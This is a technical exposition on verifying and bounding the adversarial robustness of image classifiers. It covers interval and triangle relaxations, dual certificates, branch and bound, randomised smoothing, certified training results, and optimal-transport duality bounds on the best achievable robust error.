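The prediction is correct when the margin is positive, so an image is safe if the smallest margin in its ball is positive. The verifier only needs to compute a provable lower bound $L$ on that smallest margin, not its exact value. If $L$ is positive, the image is safe, but a negative $L$ is inconclusive because the smallest margin could still be positive or negative.

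$L$ is a lower bound on a margin, and larger margins mean fewer errors, so $L$ gives an upper bound on the network's robust error, and hence on $V^*$. Certificates can therefore prove that some level of robustness is achievable, but failing to find them doesn't prove that a higher level is impossible.

### Interval propagation

Most verifiers handle networks made of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $h=\max(0,z)$, which is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise.

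Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both are 0 for a certain picture of a pig, and the adversary may change each by up to 1. The network has two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

The only other label is "airliner", and the margin of "pig" over it is $2.5-h_1-h_2$. On the unaltered picture both neurons output 0, so the margin is 2.5.

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network, one layer at a time. Each input lies in $[-1,1]$, so each weighted sum lies in $[-2,2]$. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each output lies in $[0,2]$. The margin is therefore at least $2.5-2-2=-1.5$. Because this bound is negative, the verifier can't certify the picture.

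The picture is safe. The first neuron outputs 2 only when $x_2=1$ and the second only when $x_2=-1$, so they can't both output 2 at once. The largest possible value of $h_1+h_2$ is 2, and the smallest margin is 0.5. Interval propagation doesn't establish this because it computes each neuron's range separately, without accounting for their dependence on the same inputs.

For a layer with weight matrix $W$, the midpoints of the intervals go through the layer like ordinary inputs, and the new half-widths are $|W|$ times the old ones, where $|W|$ is the entrywise absolute value of $W$. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks this method as the fastest of the main methods, but also the one with the loosest bounds.

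### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron's output depends on its weighted sum. If the sum $z$ lies between $\ell$ and $u$, with $\ell<0<u$, the graph of the ReLU is a bent line from $(\ell,0)$ through the origin to $(u,u)$. The smallest convex region that contains it is a triangle:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le \frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

If $\ell$ and $u$ have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and needs no relaxation.

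These conditions, the weighted sums and the margin are all linear, so minimising the margin subject to the conditions is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Every real behaviour of the network satisfies the conditions, so the program's minimum is no larger than the true smallest margin.

In the example, $\ell=-2$ and $u=2$, so each output is at most $z/2+1$. Adding the two limits gives

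$$h_1+h_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+2 \;=\; x_1+2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The margin is at least $-0.5$, which improves on the bound of $-1.5$ but still doesn't certify the picture. The program reaches its minimum at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, where it allows each neuron to output 1.5, although the real neurons output 1.

### Why any dual point is a certificate

A real network may have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and solving a linear program of that size for every image and every rival label is too slow. Wong and Kolter used duality to avoid this. Every linear program that minimises something has a dual, a companion program that maximises something else. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the original minimum, even if the point is not optimal.

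The example shows why. Choose a weight $t$ between 0 and 1, and add $t$ times these two terms to the margin:

$$\Big(h_1-\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}-1\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Big(h_2-\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}-1\Big).$$

The triangle relaxation requires both terms to be zero or negative, so adding them can only lower the margin. The total simplifies to

$$2.5-2t-(1-t)(h_1+h_2)-t\,x_1.$$

If we drop the triangles and keep only the intervals, the worst case is $h_1=h_2=2$ and $x_1=1$, which gives $-1.5+t$. This is a valid lower bound on the margin for every $t$ from 0 to 1. At $t=0$ it is the interval bound, and at $t=1$ it equals the minimum of the linear program.

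A poor choice of $t$ weakens the bound but never makes it false. If the constant in the margin were 3.2 instead of 2.5, the bound would be $-0.8+t$. The best choice would give 0.2, but $t=0.9$ would give 0.1, which is still positive and so still proves that the picture is safe. The proof therefore doesn't require solving the linear program to optimality, or even knowing how far from optimal the chosen point is.

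Wong and Kolter found that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces a good dual point. In the example, each neuron affects the margin with weight $-1$. Multiplying this weight by 1/2, the slope of the triangle's upper side, gives $-1/2$ for each neuron. Propagating these weights back to the inputs gives $-1$ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so an adversary with a budget of 1 can lower the margin by at most 1 through the inputs. The upper side of each of the two triangles also has an intercept of 1, which lowers the bound by another 2 in total. The bound is $2.5-1-2=-0.5$, the same as the linear program gives.

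For neurons that raise the margin, the pass uses a lower bound on the output instead. The bound $h\ge\alpha z$ is valid for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so each such neuron has one free slope. Wong and Kolter fixed these slopes with a simple formula. A later method, α-CROWN, tunes them with gradient steps, which takes longer but gives tighter bounds. In deeper networks, the verifier must first compute $\ell$ and $u$ for every neuron, layer by layer, with the same procedure, so loose bounds in early layers make the bounds in later layers looser.

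This dual concerns one network and one image, whereas the dual lower bound $D$ on $V^*$ comes from a problem in which the classifier can vary.

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many verifiers of this kind, some working on the linear program and others on its dual. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that they all face the same limit. If a verifier relaxes each neuron separately, using only the range of its weighted sum, its bound can't be better than the minimum of the triangle program. In the two-neuron example, no such verifier can give a bound above $-0.5$, although the true answer is 0.5.

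To see whether this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the best version of the program exactly for small networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with PGD, with the quick bound of Wong and Kolter, and with an exact solver limited to an hour per run. These are the errors for two MNIST networks of the same size at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1:

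| Training method | Clean error | Attacked error (PGD) | Robust error according to the exact solver | Certified error, best relaxation | Certified error, quick bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Training on Wong and Kolter's bound | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the first network, even the best relaxation failed to certify at least 27% of the images that were safe or that the solver could prove safe in an hour. The second network has a similar error under attack, but relaxations are tight for it because it was trained in a way that favored weights with this property. Salman and colleagues therefore noted that the barrier need not prevent training networks with low certified error.

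The barrier also applies only to verifiers that relax each neuron in this way. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it with a tighter relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time but uses the neuron's individual inputs, not just their weighted sum. In the example, this gives the exact minimum margin. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, the first neuron outputs at most $1+x_2$, and by the same reasoning the second outputs at most $1-x_2$. These limits add up to 2, so the margin is at least 0.5.

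### Branch and bound

The usual way to close the remaining gap is to split the problem into cases. If a neuron's weighted sum could have either sign, the verifier can handle the two signs separately. In each case the ReLU is a straight line, so the relaxation of that neuron is exact.

Take the first neuron of the example. If $x_1+x_2\le0$, then $h_1=0$ and $h_2$ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this case is finished. If $x_1+x_2\ge0$, then $h_1=x_1+x_2$, but the triangle for the second neuron still gives only $-0.5$. The verifier therefore splits this case again:

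- If $x_1-x_2\ge0$, the outputs add up to $2x_1$, which is at most 2.
- If $x_1-x_2\le0$, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 2.

The margin is at least 0.5 in all three remaining cases, so the picture is safe.

This method is called branch and bound. The bounding step lets the verifier finish a case without splitting it further, as it did with the first case here. With enough time, branch and bound either proves an image safe or finds a perturbation that fools the network. But $n$ undecided neurons produce up to $2^n$ cases, and large networks have thousands of such neurons.

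Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine branch and bound with fast bound propagation on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which builds on α-CROWN, won the competition and has produced most current figures for certified accuracy. On six recent networks trained to be easy to certify, it left 2,994 of 60,000 images undecided after 1,000 seconds each. On one of the six, it left 14.33% undecided.

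Proving robustness can take longer than training for it. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for a perturbation budget of 2/255 in about 7 hours, then spent about 73 hours certifying it. They used branch and bound only on images that AutoAttack had failed to break and three faster methods had failed to certify. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports 1,311 hours of verification for one family of networks at the same budget. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks performed best, so most of the extra time seems to have made little difference.

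A certificate is also only as reliable as the software that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but most tools offer no comparable check for a claimed proof. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so the results can differ for inputs extremely close to a decision boundary.

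### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's neurons. It defines a new classifier that returns the label the original network gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the image. If that label has probability at least $p>1/2$ under the noise, the new classifier gives the same answer everywhere within an $\ell_2$ distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the distance is 0.32. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so evaluators estimate a lower limit by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image and allows a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and it covers the smoothed classifier,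 not the original network. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the certified distance at $\sigma=0.25$ is only about 0.80. Since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, that distance covers every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to about 3.7/255, which is less than half the usual budget.

### Certified training

Ordinarily trained networks are almost impossible to certify. Wong and Kolter trained one on MNIST that had a clean error of 1.07%, but at a budget of 0.1 its attacked error was 81.68% and its certified error was 100%. They therefore trained their provably robust network to minimise an upper bound on its worst-case loss. That network had a clean error of 1.80%, an attacked error of 4.11% and a certified error of 5.82%, so the gap between attacked and certified error was less than two percentage points.

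A lower bound on the margin gives an upper bound on the loss. With a single rival label, the cross-entropy loss at margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which falls as $m$ rises. In the two-neuron example, the loss is 0.08 on the unaltered picture and 0.47 in the true worst case. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.97 on the worst-case loss, and interval propagation gives 1.70. Training on such a bound makes the network more robust and also tightens the bound.

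Interval propagation gives the best training results even though it is the loosest relaxation. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to tighter relaxations making the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. Current methods mix the interval loss with a loss on attacked images. Melis and colleagues first train a teacher network by adversarial training, then train a student with the same architecture to reproduce, on attacked images, the teacher's probabilities for the clean images. The interval loss makes up 1% of the student's training loss at a budget of 2/255 and 50% at 8/255. The mixed loss doesn't bound the worst case, so the guarantee comes entirely from running a verifier on the finished network.

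These are recent results for CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. All the networks except SortNet are seven-layer convolutional networks. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition network (Ladner and colleagues) | 2/255 | 83.54% | – | 66.04% | 33.96% |
| Wider competition network | 2/255 | 85.37% | – | 60.28% | 39.72% |
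| Student (Melis and colleagues) | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 34.92% |
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 100% |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84% | – | 40.39% | 59.61% |
| Competition network (Ladner and colleagues) | 8/255 | 57.19% | – | 35.49% | 64.51% |
| Student (Melis and colleagues) | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 64.16% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% | about 100% |

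SortNet can be certified without propagating bounds because its architecture guarantees that changing every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each score by at most $\varepsilon$. If the true class leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, no such change can alter the prediction. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this type the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. At $2/255$, however, SortNet certifies only 56.94% of images, well below the best ReLU networks.

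Certification greatly lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The student networks of Melis and colleagues are 9.46 points less accurate on these images than their teachers at a perturbation size of 2/255, and 19.86 points less accurate at 8/255. Adversarial training had already reduced the teachers' accuracy somewhat.

Progress at the larger budget has been slow. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports 35.35% certified accuracy for carefully tuned plain interval training, a method from 2018, and 35.27% for a leading method from 2024, though the newer method has 3.2 points more clean accuracy. The same paper reports that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Tuning on separate images always gave worse results at 2/255, so published figures probably somewhat overestimate certified accuracy on new images.

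### What a missing certificate leaves open

A failed proof can be weak evidence that a network is vulnerable, as the teachers show. The verifier certified none of the first ten images it tried for either teacher, with 1,000 seconds per image, so their certified accuracy is reported as about zero. Yet AutoAttack failed to break 72.41% of the images at 2/255. If AutoAttack is nearly as reliable on the teachers as it seems to be on similar networks, most of those images are safe even though the verifier can't prove it.

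The two competition networks at 2/255 are a milder case. The wider one has lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on 1,433 of its images, compared with 658 for the narrower one. The wider network's robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the narrower network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%, so the wider network may well be the more robust of the two.

Only the lowest certified error at each budget matters for bounding $V^*$. Apart from sampling error and the effects of tuning, $V^*$ on CIFAR-10 is at most 33.96% at 2/255 and at most 59.61% at 8/255. The 8/255 bound improves on the 67.76% of the small verifiable network on the RobustBench leaderboard, but is still more than twice the attacked error of the leading network there, 26.29%.

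Better verification of today's certified networks would hardly narrow that gap. At 8/255, the student's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack differ by only 85 of the 10,000 test images, so a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by less than one percentage point. The student's error is high because of how it was trained. Adversarially trained networks have much lower error under attack, but there are almost no proofs of their robustness. A verifier that could handle the leading network would probably lower the proved upper bound on $V^*$ by far more than recent advances in certified training have.

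## Duality proofs of limits that hold for every classifier

Attacks and certificates each apply to a particular trained network, but a lower bound on $V^*$ must hold for every classifier. It can therefore depend only on the data and on what the adversary is allowed to do.

Suppose that a picture of a pig and a picture of an airliner are so similar that their $\varepsilon$-balls share a point $x'$. The adversary can turn either picture into $x'$. A deterministic classifier gives $x'$ one label, so under attack it is wrong on at least one of the two pictures. A soft classifier that gives "pig" a probability of $t$ at $x'$ can give "airliner" at most $1-t$, so its chances of being right on the two pictures under attack add up to at most one. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 0.5 if each picture makes up half of the data, and at least 0.2 if the pig makes up 80% and the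 airliner 20%.

The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's weights, architecture or training. It covers ensembles, networks that add random noise to their inputs, and defences that try to clean up an image before classifying it, because all of these turn an input into a probability for each label. Masking gradients doesn't help either, because the adversary doesn't use them.

### Committing to a plan

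The same reasoning works for whole datasets. A plan for the adversary is a rule, possibly random, for moving each labelled example within the budget. The adversary must choose it before seeing the classifier. Write $r(f,a)$ for the error of classifier $f$ when the adversary follows plan $a$. Then for every $f$ and $a$,

$$\inf_g\, r(g,a) \;\le\; r(f,a) \;\le\; R(f).$$

The first inequality holds because $f$ is one of the classifiers $g$ in the infimum. The second holds because a plan chosen in advance can't do more damage to $f$ than the worst case for $f$. The left-hand side doesn't depend on $f$, so it is a floor under the robust error of every classifier, and hence a dual lower bound $D$ on $V^*$. Taking the best plan gives

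$$\sup_a \inf_f\, r(f,a) \;\le\; \inf_f \sup_a\, r(f,a) \;=\; V^*.$$

This is weak duality. The adversary normally moves second, and giving up that advantage can only help the other player.

Once the plan is fixed, the first player faces an ordinary classification problem on the altered data. The player does best by choosing the most common label at each point, and $D$ is the resulting error.

Perturbations that defeat one network often make a poor plan. Mądry and colleagues trained a network against the one-step attack FGSM, and it misclassified only 4.9% of the FGSM images. Used as a fixed plan, those images therefore can't prove a lower bound on robust error above 4.9%, even though the network's own robust error was 100%. A good plan moves examples of different classes to the same point, so that no classifier can tell them apart.

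### The linear program for a finite dataset

For a finite dataset, finding the best plan is a linear program. Suppose the dataset is the whole distribution, and let $p_v$ be the probability of example $v$. A conflict is a set of examples with different labels that the adversary can move to the same point. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) defines a conflict hypergraph, which is a graph whose edges can join more than two vertices. Each example is a vertex and each conflict is an edge. Each single example also counts as an edge.

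For a soft classifier $f$, let $q_v$ be the lowest probability that $f$ gives to the true label of $v$ anywhere in the ball around $v$. The robust accuracy of $f$ is $\sum_v p_v q_v$, or $p\cdot q$. If several examples form a conflict, their balls share a point and their true labels are all different. The probabilities that $f$ gives to those labels at that point add up to at most one, so the examples' $q_v$ do too. Let $B$ be a matrix with a row for each edge and a column for each example, with a 1 where the example belongs to the edge and a 0 elsewhere. Every classifier then satisfies $Bq\le 1$.

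Conversely, every $q\ge 0$ with $Bq\le 1$ belongs to some classifier. At an input $x'$, find all the examples within $\varepsilon$, and give each label the largest $q_v$ among its examples there. The examples that supply these values all have different labels and can all reach $x'$, so they form a conflict and their values add up to at most one. Any probability left over can go to any label. So a search over infinitely many classifiers reduces to a search over one number per example:

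$$1-V^* \;=\; \max_q\; p\cdot q \quad\text{subject to}\quad q\ge 0,\;\; Bq\le 1.$$

The dual program has one number $z_e$ per edge:

$$\min_z\; 1\cdot z \quad\text{subject to}\quad z\ge 0,\;\; B^{T}z\ge p.$$

The constraint requires the edges that contain an example to have a total weight of at least $p_v$, so that they cover it. Any feasible $q$ and $z$ then satisfy

$$p\cdot q \;\le\; (B^{T}z)\cdot q \;=\; z\cdot(Bq) \;\le\; 1\cdot z .$$

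A feasible $z$ therefore proves that no classifier has robust accuracy above $1\cdot z$, so $V^*\ge 1-1\cdot z$. A feasible $q$ gives a classifier with robust error $1-p\cdot q$, so $V^*\le 1-p\cdot q$. Both bounds hold even if $z$ and $q$ are not optimal, just as any dual point was enough to certify an image.

Dai and colleagues also show how to turn $z$ into a plan for the adversary. For each edge $e$, choose a point that all its examples can reach. When the adversary draws an example $v$ in $e$, it sends $v$ to that point with probability at most $z_e/p_v$. The constraint on $z$ ensures that these limits add up to at least one over the edges containing $v$, so the adversary can always send $v$ somewhere. Each label in $e$ then arrives through $e$ with probability at most $z_e$. The classifier can choose only one label at the point, so it classifies correctly at most $z_e$ of the probability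 arriving through $e$. Adding over all edges gives an accuracy of at most $1\cdot z$.

Overlooking a conflict removes a constraint on the classifier, which can only lower the computed floor, so researchers with large datasets can ignore the bigger conflicts and still have a valid bound. Listing a conflict that doesn't exist is more serious because it can raise the computed floor above $V^*$.

### Three examples from three classes

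The three equally likely examples $u$, $v$ and $w$ that showed the advantage of soft classifiers are also a good test of the linear program. They each come from a different class, and the adversary can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three.

A simple adversary might merge $u$ with $v$ and leave $w$ alone. This puts weight 1/3 on the edge $\{u,v\}$ and 1/3 on $\{w\}$, for a total of 2/3, which proves that $V^*\ge 1/3$. If the classifier always answers with the label of $u$, then $q=(1,0,0)$ and the error is 2/3. These two strategies show only that $V^*$ is between 1/3 and 2/3.

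Both players can do better. The adversary can put a weight of 1/6 on each of the three pairs, which sends each example to its two meeting points with equal probability. The weights sum to 1/2, so $V^*\ge 1/2$. The classifier can split its probability evenly at each meeting point, which gives $q=(1/2,1/2,1/2)$ and an error of 1/2. The two bounds match, so $V^*=1/2$, whereas the best deterministic classifier has an error of 2/3.

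If all three balls share a point, the constraint $q_u+q_v+q_w\le 1$ also applies. The adversary can send everything to the common point, with a weight of 1/3 on the edge $\{u,v,w\}$, and the optimal error rises to 2/3. A soft classifier no longer has an advantage, since a classifier that always gives the same label also has an error of 2/3.

Dai and colleagues solve both cases for unequal probabilities. The best robust accuracy is

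$$\max\big(p_u,p_v,p_w,\tfrac12\big)\;\text{ with pairs only,}\qquad \max\big(p_u,p_v,p_w\big)\;\text{ with a common point.}$$

These expressions are accuracies, although they are printed as the optimal loss. A classifier that always predicts the label of $u$ is right with probability $p_u$, so a larger $p_u$ must make the problem easier.

The common point therefore matters only if all three probabilities are below 1/2. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the optimal error is 0.4 with or without the common point. In the pairs-only case, the adversary can put 0.3 on $\{u,v\}$ and 0.3 on $\{u,w\}$, which covers $v$ and $w$ by more than the required 0.2. By complementary slackness, a standard property of linear programs, every optimal classifier then has $q_v=q_w=0$, meaning it is never robustly correct on those two examples.

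### Two classes and optimal transport

With two classes, every conflict is a pair, and the adversary's problem is to match as many examples as possible across the classes. This is a form of optimal transport, the problem of matching one distribution to another at the least total cost. Bhagoji and colleagues charge nothing for matching two inputs whose balls meet, and one for any other pair. Let $C$ be the lowest average cost of matching the whole of one class to the whole of the other. For two equally common classes, they prove that

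$$C \;=\; 1-2V^*, \qquad\text{or}\qquad V^*=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

If no balls meet, every match has cost 1 and $V^*$ is 0. If the adversary can match everything at cost 0, $V^*$ is 1/2 and no classifier does better than random guessing.

Any matching gives a lower bound on the robust error of every classifier. If the balls of a matched pair meet, the classifier's probabilities of being robustly correct on the two points sum to at most one. Otherwise, they sum to at most two. In both cases, the sum is at most one plus the pair's cost. Averaging over the matching gives $2(1-R(f)) \le 1+\text{cost}$, so $R(f)\ge(1-\text{cost})/2$. It is harder to show that some classifier attains the bound for the minimum-cost matching. Bhagoji and colleagues prove this with Kantorovich duality, the optimal transport version of linear programming duality.

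For finite data, they note, the theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem, which says that in a bipartite graph, the largest number of edges with no shared vertices equals the smallest number of vertices that touch every edge. Suppose there are three pigs at 0, 3 and 10 on a number line and three airliners at 1.5, 4.5 and 15, all equally likely. With a budget of 1, a pig and an airliner conflict if they are at most 2 apart, so the pig at 0 conflicts with the airliner at 1.5, and the pig at 3 conflicts with the airliners at 1.5 and 4.5.

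The adversary can match 0 with 1.5 and 3 with 4.5. Each pair forces one error among the six examples, so $V^*\ge 2/6$. Every conflict involves the airliner at 1.5 or the pig at 3, so a deterministic classifier that gives up on those two can get the other four right. Therefore $V^*$ is exactly 1/3. If the adversary matched 3 with 1.5 first, no other pairs would be left, and the matching would prove only that $V^*\ge 1/6$.

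Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof for classifiers whose region for one of the labels is a closed set. It uses Strassen's theorem, which expresses the same transport cost as

$$C \;=\; \sup_{A}\,\big[\,P_1(A)-P_0(A^{2\varepsilon})\,\big],$$

where $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the distributions of the two classes, $A$ is any closed region, and $A^{2\varepsilon}$ is everything within $2\varepsilon$ of it. A good region $A$ contains much of the first class but has little of the second nearby. The corresponding classifier gives the first label to everything within $\varepsilon$ of $A$. The adversary then can't push an example of the first class that starts in $A$ out of the classifier's region, but can push in any example of the second class that starts within $2\varepsilon$ of $A$.

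Suppose all pigs are at 0 and the airliners are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.1, matching a pig with an airliner adds nothing to $C$ if the airliner is at 0.2 or below. This covers 20% of airliners, so $C=0.8$ and $V^*=0.1$. The best classifier answers "pig" up to 0.1. Under attack, it still recognises every pig but fails on the nearest 20% of airliners. In general, $V^*$ here equals $\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2.

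For the same pair of classes and a budget of 3/4, Pydi and Jog give an optimal error of 3/8, but their own theorem gives 1/2. The error is 3/8 if the adversary moves only the airliners, but an adversary who also moves the pigs can make the two classes identical.

They also derive the bound $V^*\ge\frac12\big(1-W_1/2\varepsilon\big)$, which needs only the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the lowest average distance for moving one class onto the other. Similar bounds hold for other powers of distance. In the example, $W_1$ is 0.5. At $\varepsilon=0.4$ the bound is about 0.19, while the true $V^*$ is 0.4, and at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the bound is negative. The bound is loose because $W_1$ depends on how far apart the paired points are, while the adversary only needs that distance to be below $2\varepsilon$.

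If the classes are not equally common, the adversary can match only as much of the larger class as there is of the smaller one. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) extends Strassen's theorem to this case. The optimal error is then the total probability of the smaller class multiplied by the largest share of it that the adversary can match using allowed perturbations. If pigs are 10% of the data, $V^*$ cannot exceed 0.1, because always answering "airliner" gives an error of 0.1.

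### More than two classes

With more than two classes, matching pairs isn't enough, since examples from several classes can be perturbed to the same point. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) solve this problem for general distributions in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*. They and Dai's group independently came up with the three-example case.

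Write $\mu_i$ for the part of the data with label $i$, so that the $\mu_i$ have a total mass of one. The adversary moves each $\mu_i$ to some $\tilde\mu_i$, and the first formulation is

$$1-V^* \;=\; \min_{\lambda,\,\tilde\mu_1,\dots,\tilde\mu_K}\Big\{\lambda(\mathcal X)+\sum_i C_\varepsilon(\mu_i,\tilde\mu_i)\;:\;\lambda\ge\tilde\mu_i\ \text{for every } i\Big\}.$$

The cost $C_\varepsilon$ is zero if the adversary can turn $\mu_i$ into $\tilde\mu_i$ without moving anything further than $\varepsilon$, and infinite otherwise. The measure $\lambda$ must be at least as large as every $\tilde\mu_i$ at every location, and $\lambda(\mathcal X)$ is its total mass. The smallest such $\lambda$ equals the mass of the most common label at each location. The best classifier against the adversary's plan predicts that label, so the total mass of this $\lambda$ is that classifier's accuracy. The adversary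 wants the moved classes to overlap as much as possible, because overlapping classes can share the same mass in $\lambda$.

In the three-example case with pairs only, $\lambda$ has a mass of 1/6 at each of the three meeting points, or 1/2 in total. These masses are the weights $z_e$ of the linear program, each assigned to a meeting point.

García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalised barycentre problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycentre is a kind of average of several distributions, the one that minimises the total transport cost from all of them. Here each class need only cover part of $\lambda$, and the classes may have different total masses. The theory also allows for costs that grow with distance, which describe an adversary who is penalised for each move instead of being limited to a fixed distance.

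The second formulation removes $\lambda$ and works directly with groups of examples. For every set of classes $A$, the adversary chooses a measure $\pi_A$ on groups that contain one input from each class in $A$:

$$1-V^* \;=\; \min_{\{\pi_A\}}\;\sum_{A}\int \big(1+c_A(x_A)\big)\,d\pi_A(x_A),$$

subject to the condition that the groups use up exactly the data available in each class. The cost $c_A$ is zero if the inputs in the group $x_A$ can all reach one point and infinite if they can't. This is a multimarginal optimal transport problem. Ordinary transport matches two distributions, and this matches up to $K$ of them.

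Each permitted group adds one to the total per unit of mass, however many classes it includes. A group of $k$ examples has $k$ units of data, but a classifier can get at most one unit right, so it gets at least $k-1$ wrong. If no examples conflict, every group has a single member, so the total is one and $V^*$ is zero.

García Trillos and colleagues point out that forming the largest groups available isn't always the adversary's best strategy. Suppose there are six equally likely examples. Three of them, from different classes, can all reach one point, and each of the three also conflicts with its own partner among the other three. Grouping the first three forces two errors and leaves their partners without conflicts, for an error of 1/3. Matching each of the three with its partner forces three errors, which gives the optimal error of 1/2.

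For a finite dataset, the adversary always has an optimal plan that uses a finite number of destinations, each chosen for a group of at most $K$ examples. Choosing at most one image from each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 still gives more than $10^{37}$ candidate groups, but at small budgets very few of these groups contain images that can all reach a common point.

### When the floor reaches the optimum

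Weak duality always gives a valid lower bound on $V^*$. Strong duality means that the best such bound equals $V^*$, so the adversary does no worse by committing to a plan. For a finite dataset, this follows from the duality theorem for linear programs, which also guarantees that an optimal classifier and an optimal plan exist. Together they form a saddle point, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

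For two classes with general distributions in $d$-dimensional Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog prove that the two sides are equal and that an optimal deterministic classifier and an optimal pair of altered distributions exist. They extend the equality to other spaces in which every two points have a midpoint. In those spaces, they don't guarantee that an optimal classifier exists, but classifiers can get as close to optimal as desired.

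The formula with $2\varepsilon$ assumes that any two inputs within $2\varepsilon$ of each other have a midpoint to which the adversary can move both. This fails in a space where every two different points are at distance 1. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.6$, any two points are within $2\varepsilon = 1.2$ of each other, but the adversary can't move either one. The version of Bhagoji and colleagues avoids this problem because it depends directly on whether the balls overlap.

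Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extend such results to a wide class of surrogate losses, which are the losses that training minimises in place of the 0-1 loss. They also drop some of the earlier technical conditions. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) uses their theorem to recover strong duality for the 0-1 loss in a few lines. The trick is to choose a surrogate that is never below the 0-1 loss but has the same minimum once the altered data are fixed. If $f^*$ and $a^*$ are optimal for the surrogate, then

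$$D_{\text{sur}}(a^*) \;=\; D(a^*) \;\le\; R(f^*) \;\le\; R_{\text{sur}}(f^*),$$

where $D(a^*)$ is the floor from plan $a^*$ and the subscript marks the surrogate versions. Strong duality for the surrogate makes the two ends equal, so everything between them must be equal too.

When a saddle point exists, the attacker's optimal plan doesn't depend on the classifier, so an attacker who knew the plan could force an error of at least $V^*$ on any network without seeing its weights. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that their results explain transfer attacks, in which perturbations made for one network also fool another. They may be partly right, but real attackers don't compute the optimal plan, and their perturbations can also transfer because networks trained on similar data make similar mistakes.

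*On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) proves that an optimal soft classifier and a saddle point exist for any number of classes. The proof assumes a space in which bounded sets behave as they do in Euclidean space.

### Measurability and the edge of the ball

Much of this work deals with a problem in the definition of $V^*$. The robust error is the probability of drawing an example that the adversary can push into a region with the wrong label, so the set of such examples must have a well-defined probability. The usual theory assigns probabilities to Borel sets, which can be built from open sets by countably many simple operations. Pydi and Jog show that a classifier's region may be a Borel set while the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of it is not. They add that some earlier theoretical papers ignored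 such issues and therefore had incorrect proofs or insufficient assumptions.

The solution is to extend the probabilities to the universally measurable sets, a larger family that always includes the enlarged region. An easier alternative is to count every point whose distance from the region is at most $\varepsilon$, because those points form a closed set. But this can include points from which the adversary cannot reach the region. For example, the point $-\varepsilon$ is at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from the open interval from 0 to 1, but every point in the interval is further away than that. If both classes have probability densities in Euclidean space, the two definitions give the same probabilities.

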